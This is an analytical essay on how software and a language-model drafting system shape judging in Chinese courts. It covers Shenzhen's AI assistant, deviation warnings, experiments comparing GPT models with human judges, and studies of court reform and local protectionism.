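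Fan compares the judge's position to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison where a guard in a central tower could see every prisoner without being seen. The philosopher Michel Foucault used it to explain how people begin to discipline themselves when they might be watched at any moment. Knowing that a leader could look at their screens, now or years later, is enough to have this effect on judges. Jia cites Fan's article and also writes that judges work under the platform's "gaze", but he presents this as an improvement in quality control.

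### Case allocation and performance scores

Who hears a case can matter as much as who checks the draft judgment. The first judge is chosen at random, but the Yibin rules let leaders replace that judge later. Random assignment can also send related lawsuits to different judges, who may rule differently. For example, if thirty buyers sue the same developer and their cases go to ten judges, the buyers may get ten different answers.

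Shanghai's software for judges is meant to trace such cases across divisions, compare the results and warn of inconsistency. The courts also want to use the findings to improve their rules for assigning cases. Giving all thirty cases to one judge would probably save time and prevent contradictions. It would also make the choice of that judge much more important, and whoever defines a "related" case would decide when cases are no longer assigned at random.

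Judges' appraisal scores give them a further reason to follow the software. Fan explains that these scores affect a judge's grade, bonus, awards and place among the limited number of judges' posts. Courts prefer countable indicators, which information systems can collect as judges work. The intermediate court in Taizhou, Zhejiang, uses 60 risk indicators in seven categories, with red, yellow or blue warnings. Shanghai's older monitoring system checks a judge's handling of a case at 23 points against a set standard.

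Fan argues that a judge who thinks only of career and income would do best to use as little discretion as possible, because following the standard answer saves time, reduces the risk of liability and lets the judge close more cases. Fan predicts this from the incentives and does not measure how judges behave. Jia accepts part of the premise, writing that heavy caseloads make judges put deadlines before quality. He proposes more checking by machine, while Fan wants judges to recover their responsibility for the substance of a case.

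Shanghai's courts seem to know that their numbers can mislead. One of the new warnings checks how much work a judge really did on batches of similar cases, because a judge can close a hundred nearly identical claims in the time one difficult dispute takes. Another program alerts judges when a case is within seven days of its time limit or past it. The courts describe this program as a strong tool for supervision by court leaders.

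### Do the platforms bind court leaders too?

Papagianneas argues that the Jiangxi and Yibin platforms restrict leaders as well as judges. In Yibin, a division chief must respond to an alert by choosing from a list, and leaves a record that a higher court can inspect. A leader who wants to help a friend would therefore have to do it where superiors could see. Papagianneas concludes that the platforms give the party-state a controlled way to intervene in cases that matter to it, while making it harder for individual officials to abuse that power.

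This account is compatible with Fan's claim that the judge is visible and the supervisor is not. The record shows a leader's formal steps to higher courts. It does little for the judge below, who cannot watch the leader in return, and even less for the parties, who cannot complain about an intervention unless they know it happened.

The platforms also capture only what happens on them, and some leaders were already keeping their involvement off the record. Forcing leaders to click on something after an alert leaves a formal trace, which may make them more inclined to discuss cases informally, such as over lunch.

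Papagianneas's evidence again comes from officials' reports on their own projects, so it cannot show whether leaders interfere less or how judges have adapted. The officials' admissions of failure are more convincing than their claims of success, because officials had no reason to invent failures. They admitted that judges were reluctant to argue with appeal courts, and Jiangxi's high court conceded that some local courts made little effort to use the platform, which makes the "iron cage" looser than official descriptions suggest.

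These details may also have changed. Yibin's two sets of rules are no longer publicly available now that the SPC has issued national ones, and Sichuan's courts have moved to the national platform. It is unclear whether that platform still records a court leader's failure to answer a warning.

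## What changes when a language model drafts the judge's reasoning?

Similar-case searches and deviation warnings work on a judgment that a person has drafted. Since June 2024, judges in Shenzhen have also had software that writes part of the draft, and the Supreme People's Court (SPC) is now trying out the software's functions in other provinces. People who design software that helps supply the reasons for a decision can influence a judgment more directly than those who design software that only flags it, even if the judge still chooses the outcome.

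### Shenzhen's system

Shenzhen has more than 18 million residents and 4.65 million businesses, and its courts have long had too few judges for their caseload. In 2023 the city's intermediate court began developing an AI system with a Chinese technology company. *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an article in the financial news outlet Yicai, is based on an interview with Zhuang Liu, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project from the start. Liu says the court paid for the work and assigned eleven judges to it full time. He says they acted rather like product managers, making sure the software did what judges need every day.

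The system went live on 28 June 2024 for civil and commercial cases, and the courts later added administrative and criminal ones. The developers started from a leading Chinese language model, roughly the size of GPT-3.5, and trained it further on all the laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations in force, along with judgments from the public judgments site and the People's Court Case Database. They also used legal books and articles, and exchanges from Fadawang, the SPC's internal service where judges ask more senior colleagues legal questions.

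The system also searches legal databases and gives the model the relevant passages to write from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes the model less likely to invent a provision. Liu says many judges who used the system told him that it hardly ever invented one.

The system reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, then summarises the facts and lists the points in dispute. It also suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, a feature the court considers most useful for inexperienced judges. Its core function is to draft the reasons for the judgment once the judge has reached a provisional decision. In 2026 the courts added agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Some of them prepare procedural documents and close files after the judge confirms.

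Yicai reported in June 2026 that the system had helped with more than 600,000 cases. By the end of August the number had passed 700,000, according to *人工智能司法应用的深圳实践* (2026), a white paper on the Shenzhen courts' experience. The system had also helped draft 678,000 documents. Its designers left out any button that generates a verdict because Chinese rules allow AI only to assist.

### The judge decides, the model writes, the judge revises

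Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe Shenzhen's project as arguably the world's first systematic use of a language model to write judicial opinions. Liu visited about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024. In the pattern they identify, the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons to support it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment.

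Liu and Li expect this pattern to last however good the models become, because the judge remains responsible for the judgment. Liu also told Yicai that models cannot yet assess complicated evidence well enough to decide cases. I think the argument from responsibility is stronger, since models are improving quickly and judges' lifelong liability has not changed since 2015.

The system also does work outside this pattern. Before the judge makes the initial decision, the model may have summarised the file, listed the disputed points and suggested questions. Suppose a borrower mentions, deep in a bundle of messages, that the lender agreed to waive the interest. If the model lists only the size of the loan as disputed, the judge may never ask about the waiver. The judge would still have decided before the model wrote any reasons, but on the basis of the model's account of the dispute.

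The summaries can also catch details that a judge misses. One senior judge who handles complicated company cases told Liu that he could write down every fact and still miss a detail, whereas the AI did not forget. Many judges resisted the system at first because they had to learn a new way of working, but most of them came to use it often. Judges who handle small loans were less interested because their cases need little reasoning. Some judges found the system of limited use in the most complicated cases, although others used it to draft reasons in complex company disputes.

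One court vice-president worried that judges who are good with AI would get faster while their colleagues fell behind. In a system that scores judges on the cases they close, that gap could push reluctant judges to use the model even if no one orders them to.

### Can fluent reasons harden a first impression?

Writing reasons is partly a way to test a decision. A judge who intends to reject a claim may find, while explaining why, that the reasons do not hold up, and change the result. A language model can usually produce a well-organised argument for whatever result the judge gives it, so the judge may never notice the problem. Liu said in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want".

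Liu and his colleagues describe a possible "echo of bias", in which the model selects information and arguments that support the judge's first view, and the judge then reads them as confirmation. This could happen even if the model itself is unbiased. A more skilful model could make the problem worse, because clumsy reasons give the judge cause to reconsider.

Liu and Li tested the idea in an experiment with real judges and got mixed evidence. In 2026 Liu still described it as a researcher's worry without enough evidence to confirm it. The model could also reduce errors overall. Suppose a judge's first view is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and writing the reasons by hand exposes half of those mistakes, leaving five wrong judgments. If the judge revises the model's reasons instead and notices only a fifth of the mistakes, eight remain. But if the model's summaries also halve the number of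 wrong first views, the judge starts with five mistakes and ends with four. Nobody has published these rates for Shenzhen, so it isn't clear whether the system makes judgments better or worse.

### What do the output figures show?

Cases per judge rose from 495 in 2024 to 744 in 2025. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that would have cut the average time per case from about four hours to two hours and forty minutes. The white paper also reports that the appeal rate fell 48% and that the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell 65%.

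These are large changes, and the model probably contributed to them. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) reports that it cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to a few minutes. But the white paper also attributes the gains to better case management, more specialised handling of cases and stronger staff motivation. The courts introduced the system for civil and commercial cases across the whole city at once, so there is no similar group of Shenzhen judges without it to use as a comparison. The 2024 figures are not a clean baseline either, because judges had the system for half of that year.

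A change in the mix of cases could also explain much of the rise in cases closed per judge. Suppose a small-loan claim takes a judge one hour and any other case takes six. If loan claims grow from 39% to 66% of the caseload, a judge who works 2,000 hours closes about 740 cases instead of about 495, without any help from AI. Routine loan cases may also be appealed less often, which would lower the appeal rate. I don't know of any evidence that Shenzhen's caseload changed this much, but I can't rule it out from the published averages.

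The fall in reversals is even harder to interpret because district courts and the intermediate court above them use the same system. The trial judges may be making fewer mistakes, or the appeal judges may be reading summaries that leave out the same facts.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups to isolate a model's effect. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT with training on how to use it, another received the assistant with a general course on law and technology, and the third took only the general course. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

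This figure is not directly comparable with Shenzhen's 50%, because the two systems differ and many judges in a typical Pakistani district did not have the assistant. But the trial does show that training affects use, as judges with specific training used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course. As the SPC extends Shenzhen's functions to other courts, it could run a similar test by choosing at random which courts get them first.

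### A model that follows the law every time

A model's habits of legal reasoning could also affect judgments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The precedent supported conviction in some versions and reversal in others. The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference that should not have affected the legal question.

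The judges gave little weight to the precedent and were more lenient with the sympathetic defendant, while the model followed the precedent regardless of sympathy. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. Law students who took the same test decided much like the model. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means applying legal rules without adjusting for sympathy, policy or a sense of justice.

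They also tried to change this with prompts. When they asked the model to decide as a legal realist, who would consider the moral and practical consequences, it still upheld the conviction every time and only made its reasons sound more realist. None of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, although it had influenced their decisions. Reasons that leave out what decided a case therefore predate AI.

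*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) later tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case from an earlier experiment with 61 federal judges. The court had to choose between Kansas law, which capped part of the compensation at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which allowed the full $750,000. Judges in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while judges in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The designers of the earlier experiment took this to be the home state of both parties. GPT-5 chose the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The federal judges did so only 52% of the time, and they applied the cap less often than the law seemed to require.

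Posner and Saran are not sure that South Dakota law has only one right answer, so GPT-5 may not have clearly outperformed the judges. The state's test lists several connections for a judge to weigh, including the place of the injury, and the judges weighed them differently. If the test does leave a choice, the judges used their discretion, while GPT-5 reached the same result in all 100 South Dakota runs. Such consistency would treat the parties equally, which is an advantage, but it would also remove the variety of judgment that lets one court notice a harsh result that others have accepted.

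Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness either. An older model, GPT-4.1, applied the law of the parties' home state every time, even in Wyoming, where the rule plainly required something else. A court that replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would have reversed the result of every Wyoming case.

Other tests give reason to doubt that models simply apply the law. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models on 177,100 sets of case facts and found widespread inconsistency and bias. A model that ignores one kind of irrelevant information may also respond to another. *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, by Xie, He and colleagues, found that adding social media sentiment to the input changed the outcomes models reached in Chinese labour disputes.

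None of these experiments reproduces Shenzhen's arrangement. The American ones used general models, not ones fine-tuned for courts, and let the model decide. In Shenzhen, formalism would probably matter most when the model lists the issues, because the model might leave out fairness concerns that would lead a judge to depart from the usual result. Once the judge has decided, the greater risk is that the model will argue for any result.

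### Suzhou's assistant and the Faxin model

Suzhou, in Jiangsu province, built a "judicial assistant" that also reviews files and drafts documents. It answers judges' questions about a case and supervises hearings online. Yicai describes the city's approach as based on breaking cases into elements, whereas Shenzhen's covers the whole process from filing to enforcement. China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025), citing a report by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says about 655 judges used the assistant in 132,000 cases, and in most of them it cut the time spent on files and drafting by about half. That figure measures only speed, and a judge could save as much time by checking less.

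Others can build such assistants on Faxin, a language model that the People's Court Press, the SPC's publishing house, unveiled in November 2024. Sprick (2026), in *AI for China’s Courts*, describes it as the SPC's first language model of its own, though not the first that Chinese developers made for the courts. At its launch, it drew on 320 million pieces of legal data, according to China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024).

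At the launch, the publisher's editor-in-chief promised that the technology and data would be "safe and under control", according to Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024). Part of that promise is ordinary data protection. Liu points out that many judges in China and elsewhere already use commercial chatbots privately, which risks leaking parties' information. Shenzhen runs its model on a network physically separate from the internet. A court can also check and correct its own system, which it cannot do with a chatbot on a judge's phone.

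The Supreme People's Court (SPC) has built the functions of Shenzhen's system into its national platform and is now trying them in 23 courts in 11 provinces, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a post from a Guizhou broadcaster. In November 2026 the SPC consulted legislators, scholars and lawyers on draft rules for AI-assisted adjudication. It said it had trained its own model on laws, judicial interpretations, policy documents and many cases from courts across the country. One participant argued that including the Case Database and Fadawang would give parties in different regions judgments of equal quality. Another wanted the SPC to listen to more front-line judges.

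### Where could control enter?

The most obvious change is in the choice of sources. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares how courts make sure that AI is reliable. Common-law courts mostly rely on the opposing party to expose a false citation in a given case, while Chinese courts try to prevent errors by controlling what goes into the system. Lim and Akdemir argue that the party-state therefore decides in advance what counts as reliable, and that litigants and judges have little chance to question it.

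The public judgments that went into Shenzhen's model are not a neutral sample, because the judgments site has gaps. Courts posted 19.2 million documents there in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023. Since January 2024 the courts have also had an internal library of judgments that only their staff can search. A model trained on that library might learn from a fuller record, but nobody outside the courts could check what it had learned.

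Fadawang could influence judgments more directly. A senior judge's answer to a question from one court can appear in the drafts of judges elsewhere who did not ask it. This may spread good advice, but it also lets a superior's opinion affect a judgment without an appeal. If newer models follow the legal texts they receive as closely as GPT-5 did, whoever chooses those texts will have more influence over the result.

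Fine-tuning and prompts leave fewer visible signs. Developers teach a model what good reasons look like by fine-tuning it on examples, and can prompt it to arrange every judgment under the same headings. If a template for loan disputes had no heading for unfair terms, judges could still consider them but would have to remember to add them. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which is based on fieldwork, describes platforms that propose corrections when a draft departs from earlier judgments. With a language model, the correction could be a finished paragraph that the judge accepts with one click, while keeping the original might require a written explanation to court leaders.

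Central updates could change all of this at once. Shenzhen's developers updated their system more than 500 times in just over two years, and such frequent updates let them fix mistakes quickly. When the SPC changes its reading of a law through a judicial interpretation, it publishes a dated text that lawyers can cite and criticise. A new prompt could similarly change how a law is read in thousands of drafts without any announcement. Shenzhen's system logs its analysis and the judge's decisions, so auditors could in principle trace an error to a particular version. Court leaders could also use the logs to see which judges often reject the model's drafts, though it is unclear whether they are allowed to.

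China's content rules for generative AI probably don't apply directly to a closed court system. The interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and make their output more accurate. Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts institutions that use the technology without offering such a service. Faxin, by contrast, also serves the public, and its developers have registered it with the cyberspace authority.

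The rules could still affect judges indirectly. A court that builds on a commercial model may inherit the limits its developer added for public use, and courts can add their own, as Shanghai did when it ordered a political content filter. These limits would hardly matter in a dispute over a car loan, but if a petitioner sued the local government, the model might omit an allegation from its summary or soften the reasons, and the judge might not realise that anything was missing.

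## How far do the systems change what judges do?

Shenzhen's courts know how many documents their model has helped draft, but that number does not show whether the model changed the outcome of any case. Most published figures about court software have the same limit. Four kinds of evidence bear on how judges behave, but each answers only part of the question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
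| --- | --- | --- |
| Official figures | Which courts have a system and how much work goes through it | Whether judges follow its advice |
| Fieldwork in courts | How judges experience the software | How common that experience is |
| Studies of published judgments | Which cases judges cite and how much sentences vary | Any influence that leaves no mark on the text |
| Comparisons before and after adoption | Whether appeals or results changed | Which of several reforms changed them |

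### A role in every verdict?

In 2022 the South China Morning Post, citing the Supreme People's Court (SPC), reported that AI had a role in every verdict in China. The report, Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, was about a journal article by Xu Jianfeng, director of the SPC's information centre, and his colleagues.

Xu and his colleagues claim less in the article itself, *我国智慧法院体系工程的模式框架和创新实践* (2022). They write that the courts' networks reach every judge's desk, and that the software can recommend laws and similar cases, help with drafting and look for errors. They do not write that judges use these functions in every case. The system they describe could hardly work so uniformly, because local courts pay for their own software, run it independently and put their own needs first. They also complain of serious "information islands".

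The reported savings also appear overstated. Chen reported that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third, but the article reports a cut of more than 30%, and only in clerical work at the desk. Chen also reported that the public saved 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021, which the article gives as about 200,000 person-years. That makes 8,500 hours per person per year, which seems to include nights and weekends. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the saving would be 400 million hours. The article values the total saving at about 302.4 billion yuan, or 1.5 million yuan per person-year, without explaining how it reached that figure.

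The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the same newspaper report and added that SPC rules oblige judges to follow the system's advice or explain in writing why they did not. That overstates the 2020 national rules, which require a written response only when a party cites a guiding case, although some local platforms do require an explanation.

According to a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences report on court informatisation, which Fan cites, 3,256 of China's about 3,500 courts had software at the end of 2021 that could send judges similar cases automatically, and 3,191 had software that could help write the search report. These figures don't measure how much judges relied on the software.

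### Inside the courts

Jiajun Luo, a legal scholar at New York University, combined fieldwork with official documents in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*. Judges in one Jiangsu court told him that their platform offered "multiple-choice justice". The platform drafts whole opinions from templates, from the facts to the verdict, and leaves judges little room to add their own views before the text is final.

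Luo also describes judges who start from the outcome the system recommends and then look for earlier cases to justify it. Liu and Li found the opposite order in Shenzhen, where the judge reaches a provisional decision before the model writes the reasons. Both accounts could be right, since the two courts use different software. Litigants in Luo's study reported that keyword-based filing systems may reject complex or unusual claims. Studies of judgments would not include claims rejected at filing.

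Luo does not report how many courts he visited, how many judges he spoke to, how many of them complained, or how often a deviation warning led a judge to change a draft. The remark about multiple choice might come from judges with hundreds of identical loan claims, who would have filled in a template anyway, or from judges in disputes where the missing options mattered. The remark is good evidence that some judges feel constrained, but it gives little indication of how many do.

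Software can also affect parts of the same court differently. Zhang Qichen's 2025 study of a county court, *红利差异与组织失序*, found that the enforcement department, which makes losing parties comply with judgments, got less help from technology than other departments. Zhang attributes this to the nature of its work and its position in the court's hierarchy. Its staff shortage grew worse, and it sacrificed quality for speed, which exposed it to more petitions. A court-wide average could hide this if time saved in the trial divisions offset the extra strain in enforcement.

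Court staff have also criticised the matching. In *从经验理性到数字理性* (2024), Xiao Kai and two colleagues at the Hongkou District court in Shanghai list problems with built-in similar-case tools, including their data, how they process information, their algorithms and how judges are supposed to use the results. These criticisms deserve some weight because the writers support the technology and want to improve it. *类案检索技术研究综述* (2024), a technical survey, compares the public judgments site, the SPC's Faxin database and the commercial database PKULaw, and concludes that most Chinese platforms for finding similar cases are at an early stage and lack stable algorithms that can explain their results. Stern, Liebman and colleagues had warned in *Automating Fairness?* (2021) that the courts' data were incomplete and their algorithms often untested.

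The Decoder quotes Sun Yubao, a judge in Yangzhou, who thinks people expect too much of AI, and the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan, who fears that it limits judges' discretion and lets technology companies erode judicial power. Even poor software can have both effects if judges must explain every decision to reject its advice.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of a representative sample of Chinese judges on how often they use these tools, how often the matches are wrong and how they get round the alerts. A judge could, for example, describe a fact differently so that a draft fits the norm, but nobody has counted how often judges do this.

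### What judges write about earlier cases

Judgments provide firmer evidence of how judges treat the cases they are supposed to consult. A legal study examined 10,105 judgments from the public site, most from 2019 to 2021. It covers both guiding cases and the similar-case searches that became compulsory in certain situations in July 2020.

A keyword search for guiding cases found 4,794 judgments, of which 1,039 remained after they were read. Most of the rest were excluded because a litigant had mistaken some other selected case for a guiding case. A search for the phrase "similar-case search" found 5,311 judgments, of which 4,945 were relevant. Linked judgments were then merged, because appeal judgments often copy long passages from the lower court's judgment, and thirty buyers suing one developer may get thirty nearly identical judgments. This left 806 disputes that mentioned a guiding case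 and 2,883 that mentioned a similar-case search.

Litigants cited guiding cases in 622 disputes. Courts gave no response in 524 of them, although the SPC requires one. They responded in the other 98 and openly followed the cited case in 24, or about 4% of the 622. Judges were more interested in guiding cases they found themselves, and raised one without prompting in 173 disputes. When litigants raised similar-case searches, courts ignored the point in 85% of disputes, though no rule requires a written answer unless a guiding case is involved.

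These numbers do not support the view, held by the law firm Han Kun among others, that guiding cases bind judges in practice. The usual argument is that judges fear reversal on appeal, but the study found no appeal court that openly overturned a judgment because the judge had not followed a guiding case. In a couple of disputes, an appeal court ordered a new trial because the lower court had ignored a guiding case that a litigant cited. Appeal courts also sent some cases back, in stricter language, because nobody had done a similar-case search. Judges therefore risk more by skipping the procedure than by disagreeing with the cases it finds.

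Judges also kept considerable discretion over what a guiding case means. Guiding Case No. 24 accounts for 101 of the 173 unprompted uses. In that case, a car hit a pedestrian whose brittle bones made the fracture worse, and the court ruled that this did not justify reducing the compensation. Judges mostly limited the case to traffic accidents and compulsory insurance, rather than treating it as a general rule that whoever injures a frail person pays in full. Some cut the compensation by as much as 80% or 90% when the victim had a serious illness.

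The study can only detect influence that judges admit to. Search reports are confidential, and judges who mention a search almost never name the cases it found. Research that compares the wording of judgments suggests that judges rely on guiding cases many times more often than they cite them. One basic-court judge wrote that a ruling by the intermediate court above had "weak, latent binding force" on him. The sample also ends before the SPC opened its Case Database in 2024 and began to count its use in appraisals, so judges may now mention earlier cases more often.

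Its most surprising finding is that searches are changing how judges establish facts. One judge searched for the usual daily compensation for the loss of a lorry in his city, which spared the parties the cost of proving it. Another court, deciding whether a married couple shared a debt, considered statements the wife had made in two earlier lawsuits before a different court. Courts also look up how many compensation claims a shopper has brought, to decide whether the shopper is an ordinary consumer or makes a living from such claims. One woman objected that this invaded her privacy, and the appeal court replied that the judge was only doing his job. In these cases the software gives judges more power, because they can use information the parties did not present.

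### How much do sentences differ between judges?

Deviation warnings are supposed to reduce differences between judges, so how much they can change depends on how large those differences are. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, measured them in nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Which judge heard the case explained between 5% and 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, but a small number departed from it markedly, a few of them for several offences.

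If these percentages are shares of the variance, as is usual in such studies, warnings could correct fairly little. In the invented theft cases used earlier, the average sentence was 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6. Removing every difference between judges would reduce the standard deviation only to between about 5.7 and 5.8 months. Most of the remaining variation would reflect differences between the cases, though some would come from individual judges' inconsistency. But an outlier judge could make a large difference to a defendant's sentence. Wu recommends concentrating on those judges, which would affect far fewer drafts than a warning system for everyone.

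A computer can also look for unusual sentences instead of unusual judges. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of AI-assisted sentencing, trained a model on 460,486 judgments to predict sentences, then looked for the actual sentences that differed most from its predictions. Deviations were most common in cases of dealing in obscene material for profit, harbouring criminals and misappropriating funds. Legal experts then examined two representative cases, a very small check on whether the program can find unusual sentences. Neither study tests whether a judge who receives a warning changes the sentence, or whether the change is an improvement.

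### Comparisons before and after adoption

The closest thing to such a test concerns software that assigns cases to judges. In *Algorithm as Manager*, a preliminary draft, Zuo (2025) analysed 66 million court documents from 2014 to 2021. Over that period, Chinese courts stopped assigning cases by hand. Of the 26 provinces studied, eight switched to random assignment and 18 to machine learning, in which a program trained on past cases picks the judge. Because provinces switched at different times, Zuo could compare changes in provinces that had switched with changes in those that had not yet switched.

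Random assignment lowered an index of court performance, which combines the number of cases handled with appeals and reversals, by 0.054, mainly because appeals rose. An index of judges' effort fell by 0.114, as judgments became shorter and cited fewer legal provisions. If these figures are read as standard deviations, a median court would fall to about the 48th percentile for performance and the 45th for effort. Zuo attributes this to managers no longer giving harder cases to more experienced judges. Assignment by machine learning had no significant effect on either index, probably because it largely reproduced the managers' choices.

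The result depends on the assumption that the timing of each province's switch was unrelated to how its courts were already changing. Zuo argues that budgets, procurement and leaders' preferences determined the timing. But the SPC's 2015 rules that promoted random assignment also stopped court leaders from approving most judgments, and a province might have carried out both reforms together. Appeals could then have increased because superiors were no longer correcting judges' decisions. The provinces that chose machine learning went through the same reform without a significant fall in performance, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

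Court technology can also affect who wins. In *Women in the Courtroom*, Chen, Chen and Yang (2025) studied 6 million civil judgments from 2014 to 2018, when courts had to start broadcasting hearings live on a central website. Women were less likely than men to win, and the gap narrowed as courts broadcast more. The study did not involve AI, but it is relevant to Fan's argument that judges behave differently when someone might be watching. Judges may respond differently to a division chief than to the public, because the chief can affect their careers and may want something other than equal treatment.

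No comparable study of deviation warnings or the Four Types platforms seems to exist, so nobody knows how many sentences or appeals they have changed.

### Why the effects are hard to isolate

The effects of the systems are hard to separate from those of other reforms. Papagianneas stresses that the digitisation of 2013 to 2022 ran alongside many other changes to the judiciary. Within a few years, judges had to requalify for their posts, became liable for life for their cases and had to search for similar cases. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2025), Fan sees a longer pattern, in which courts tighten management each time a reform gives judges more power. The latest round, from 2023, brought the review system and a new set of quality indicators. If sentences in a province became more uniform in 2024, the cause could be a software alert, a division chief who read the drafts or a judge worried about a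 score.

A court may also adopt the software in response to the problem a researcher wants to measure. A court that buys a warning system after an unusually bad year for reversals will probably do better the next year with or without it, since such a year is usually partly bad luck. Pilot courts may have keener leaders and better technicians than other courts.

Published judgments are also hard to generalise from because courts do not publish all of them and the share published has changed over time. *法学研究中裁判文书运用的方法论检讨* (He Ting, 2022) reviewed how criminal-law articles in leading Chinese journals used judgments, and found weaknesses in how researchers obtained and sampled them and in how far they generalised from them. Researchers often cannot know how many judgments exist in total, so they cannot tell whether their sample is representative.

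Selective publication can easily look like an effect of the software. In the theft example, about 13% of sentences lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average. Suppose a court installs a warning system and, in the same year, stops publishing half of those unusual judgments. It withholds fewer than 7% of its judgments, but the spread in the published ones falls from 6 months to about 5.3, even though no defendant's sentence has changed. Removing all the differences between judges that Wu measured would reduce the spread by less.

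The most important evidence, how judges' drafts change after an alert, never becomes public. If a judge drafts a sentence of 12 months, receives an alert and changes it to 15, the judgment shows only 15, just as it would if the judge had wanted 15 from the start. Even the court's own logs would not show the system's influence on a judge who has learned where the threshold lies and no longer drafts sentences below it. Fewer alerts could therefore mean that judges have come to agree with the norm, that they have given up resisting it, or that the designer has changed the threshold so that fewer drafts trigger an alert.

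### What a convincing study would need

A good study would first need to choose at random which judges or courts get the software, so that the comparison is fair. Pakistan's trial of JudgeGPT did this. Mehmood and colleagues also registered their analysis in advance and combined surveys, court statistics, judges' opinions and logs of what judges asked the program. The logs helped to explain the results by showing that trained judges used the program more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where its mistakes are harder to spot.

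Some courts could run the program silently, recording the alerts it would have sent without showing them to anyone. Researchers could then isolate the effect of an alert by comparing what happened to similar drafts with and without one. A third group of judges could receive alerts that their superiors did not see. If judges changed their drafts much more often when the division chief also got a copy, most of the alerts' effect would come from supervision rather than from the information in them.

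The study would need every draft from before the alert, the final judgment and any appeal, including those in unpublished cases. It would also need judges from elsewhere to assess a sample of the results without knowing which drafts had set off an alert. Agreement with the software is a poor measure by itself. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of the Public Safety Assessment, an American risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

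A large city could supply enough sentences to detect even a small effect, so sample size would not be the main obstacle. Suppose an alert moves the average theft sentence by 0.6 months, as in the earlier example where judges went only a tenth of the way towards a norm of 30 months. If sentences have a standard deviation of 6 months, researchers would need about 1,570 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Sentences by the same judge resemble one another, so if each judge contributed 20 and judges differed as much as Wu found, that number would rise to between about 3,100 and 4,800.

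Getting access would be much harder. The systems in Shanghai and Shenzhen already log how judges respond to them, so the courts hold much of the data such a study would use, but an outside researcher could not do one without the courts' permission.

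## Can central control make courts fairer?

Deviation warnings remain untested, but economists have measured the effects of a related reform that moved control of local courts' funding and appointments from county and city governments to higher levels of the party-state. Their studies are the best evidence that control from above can help litigants, and they also show who gains little from it.

### The home side

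Local protectionism means a region's authorities favour their own firms over outsiders. In China, a company must normally sue another where the defendant is based, usually in a basic court. Before the reform, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, the local government approved the court's budget, including judges' salaries and bonuses, and the local legislature had the final say on promotions. A judge who ruled against the county's largest taxpayer therefore risked annoying the people who controlled their pay and career. In a Supreme People's Court survey just before the reform, 68% of local judges named local protectionism as the major reason for biased rulings.

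In remarks quoted in *国家巡回法庭与资本跨区流动* (Song, Cao and Ma, 2023), Xi Jinping also complained that local leaders use their power and connections to meddle in cases, so that lawsuits have a home side and an away side. Internet users joke about companies that cannot lose at home, such as Tencent, which reportedly wins 88% of its cases in its own district of Shenzhen. A high win rate is weak evidence of favouritism, since a company with good lawyers can settle the cases it expects to lose. *How Courts Act as Institutional Actors in Governance* (Yang, Jiang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of Tencent's cases in that district that found no conclusive evidence of favouritism.

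Changes of leadership give a better test because a firm can lose its connection to an official while otherwise staying the same. *Cronies in the Courtroom* (Cai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used such changes to study 1.57 million judgments in lawsuits between firms. It found that firms with ties to a city's party leaders were more likely to win than firms without such ties.

### Moving the money and the posts

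In November 2013 the party's Central Committee called on provinces to manage the funds and staff of local courts. The SPC started with 152 courts in 2014 and added courts from a mix of regions each year. By the end of 2021 more than 70% of China's roughly 3,500 local courts had made the change.

The slow schedule let Liu and colleagues compare courts that had changed with courts that had not yet changed. They collected 133 million court documents from 2014 to 2021 and picked out more than 6 million lawsuits between firms. The loser is supposed to pay the court fees, so they scored each side by the share of the fees the other side had to pay. When an outside firm sued a local firm, the local firm's average score was 45%.

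| Local firm that an outside firm sues | Change in its win rate after the reform |
| --- | --- |
| All local firms | Down 3.3 percentage points, or 7.3% |
| Firms with contracts from the county or city government | Down 15.8% |
| Firms with contracts from the provincial or central government | No detectable change |
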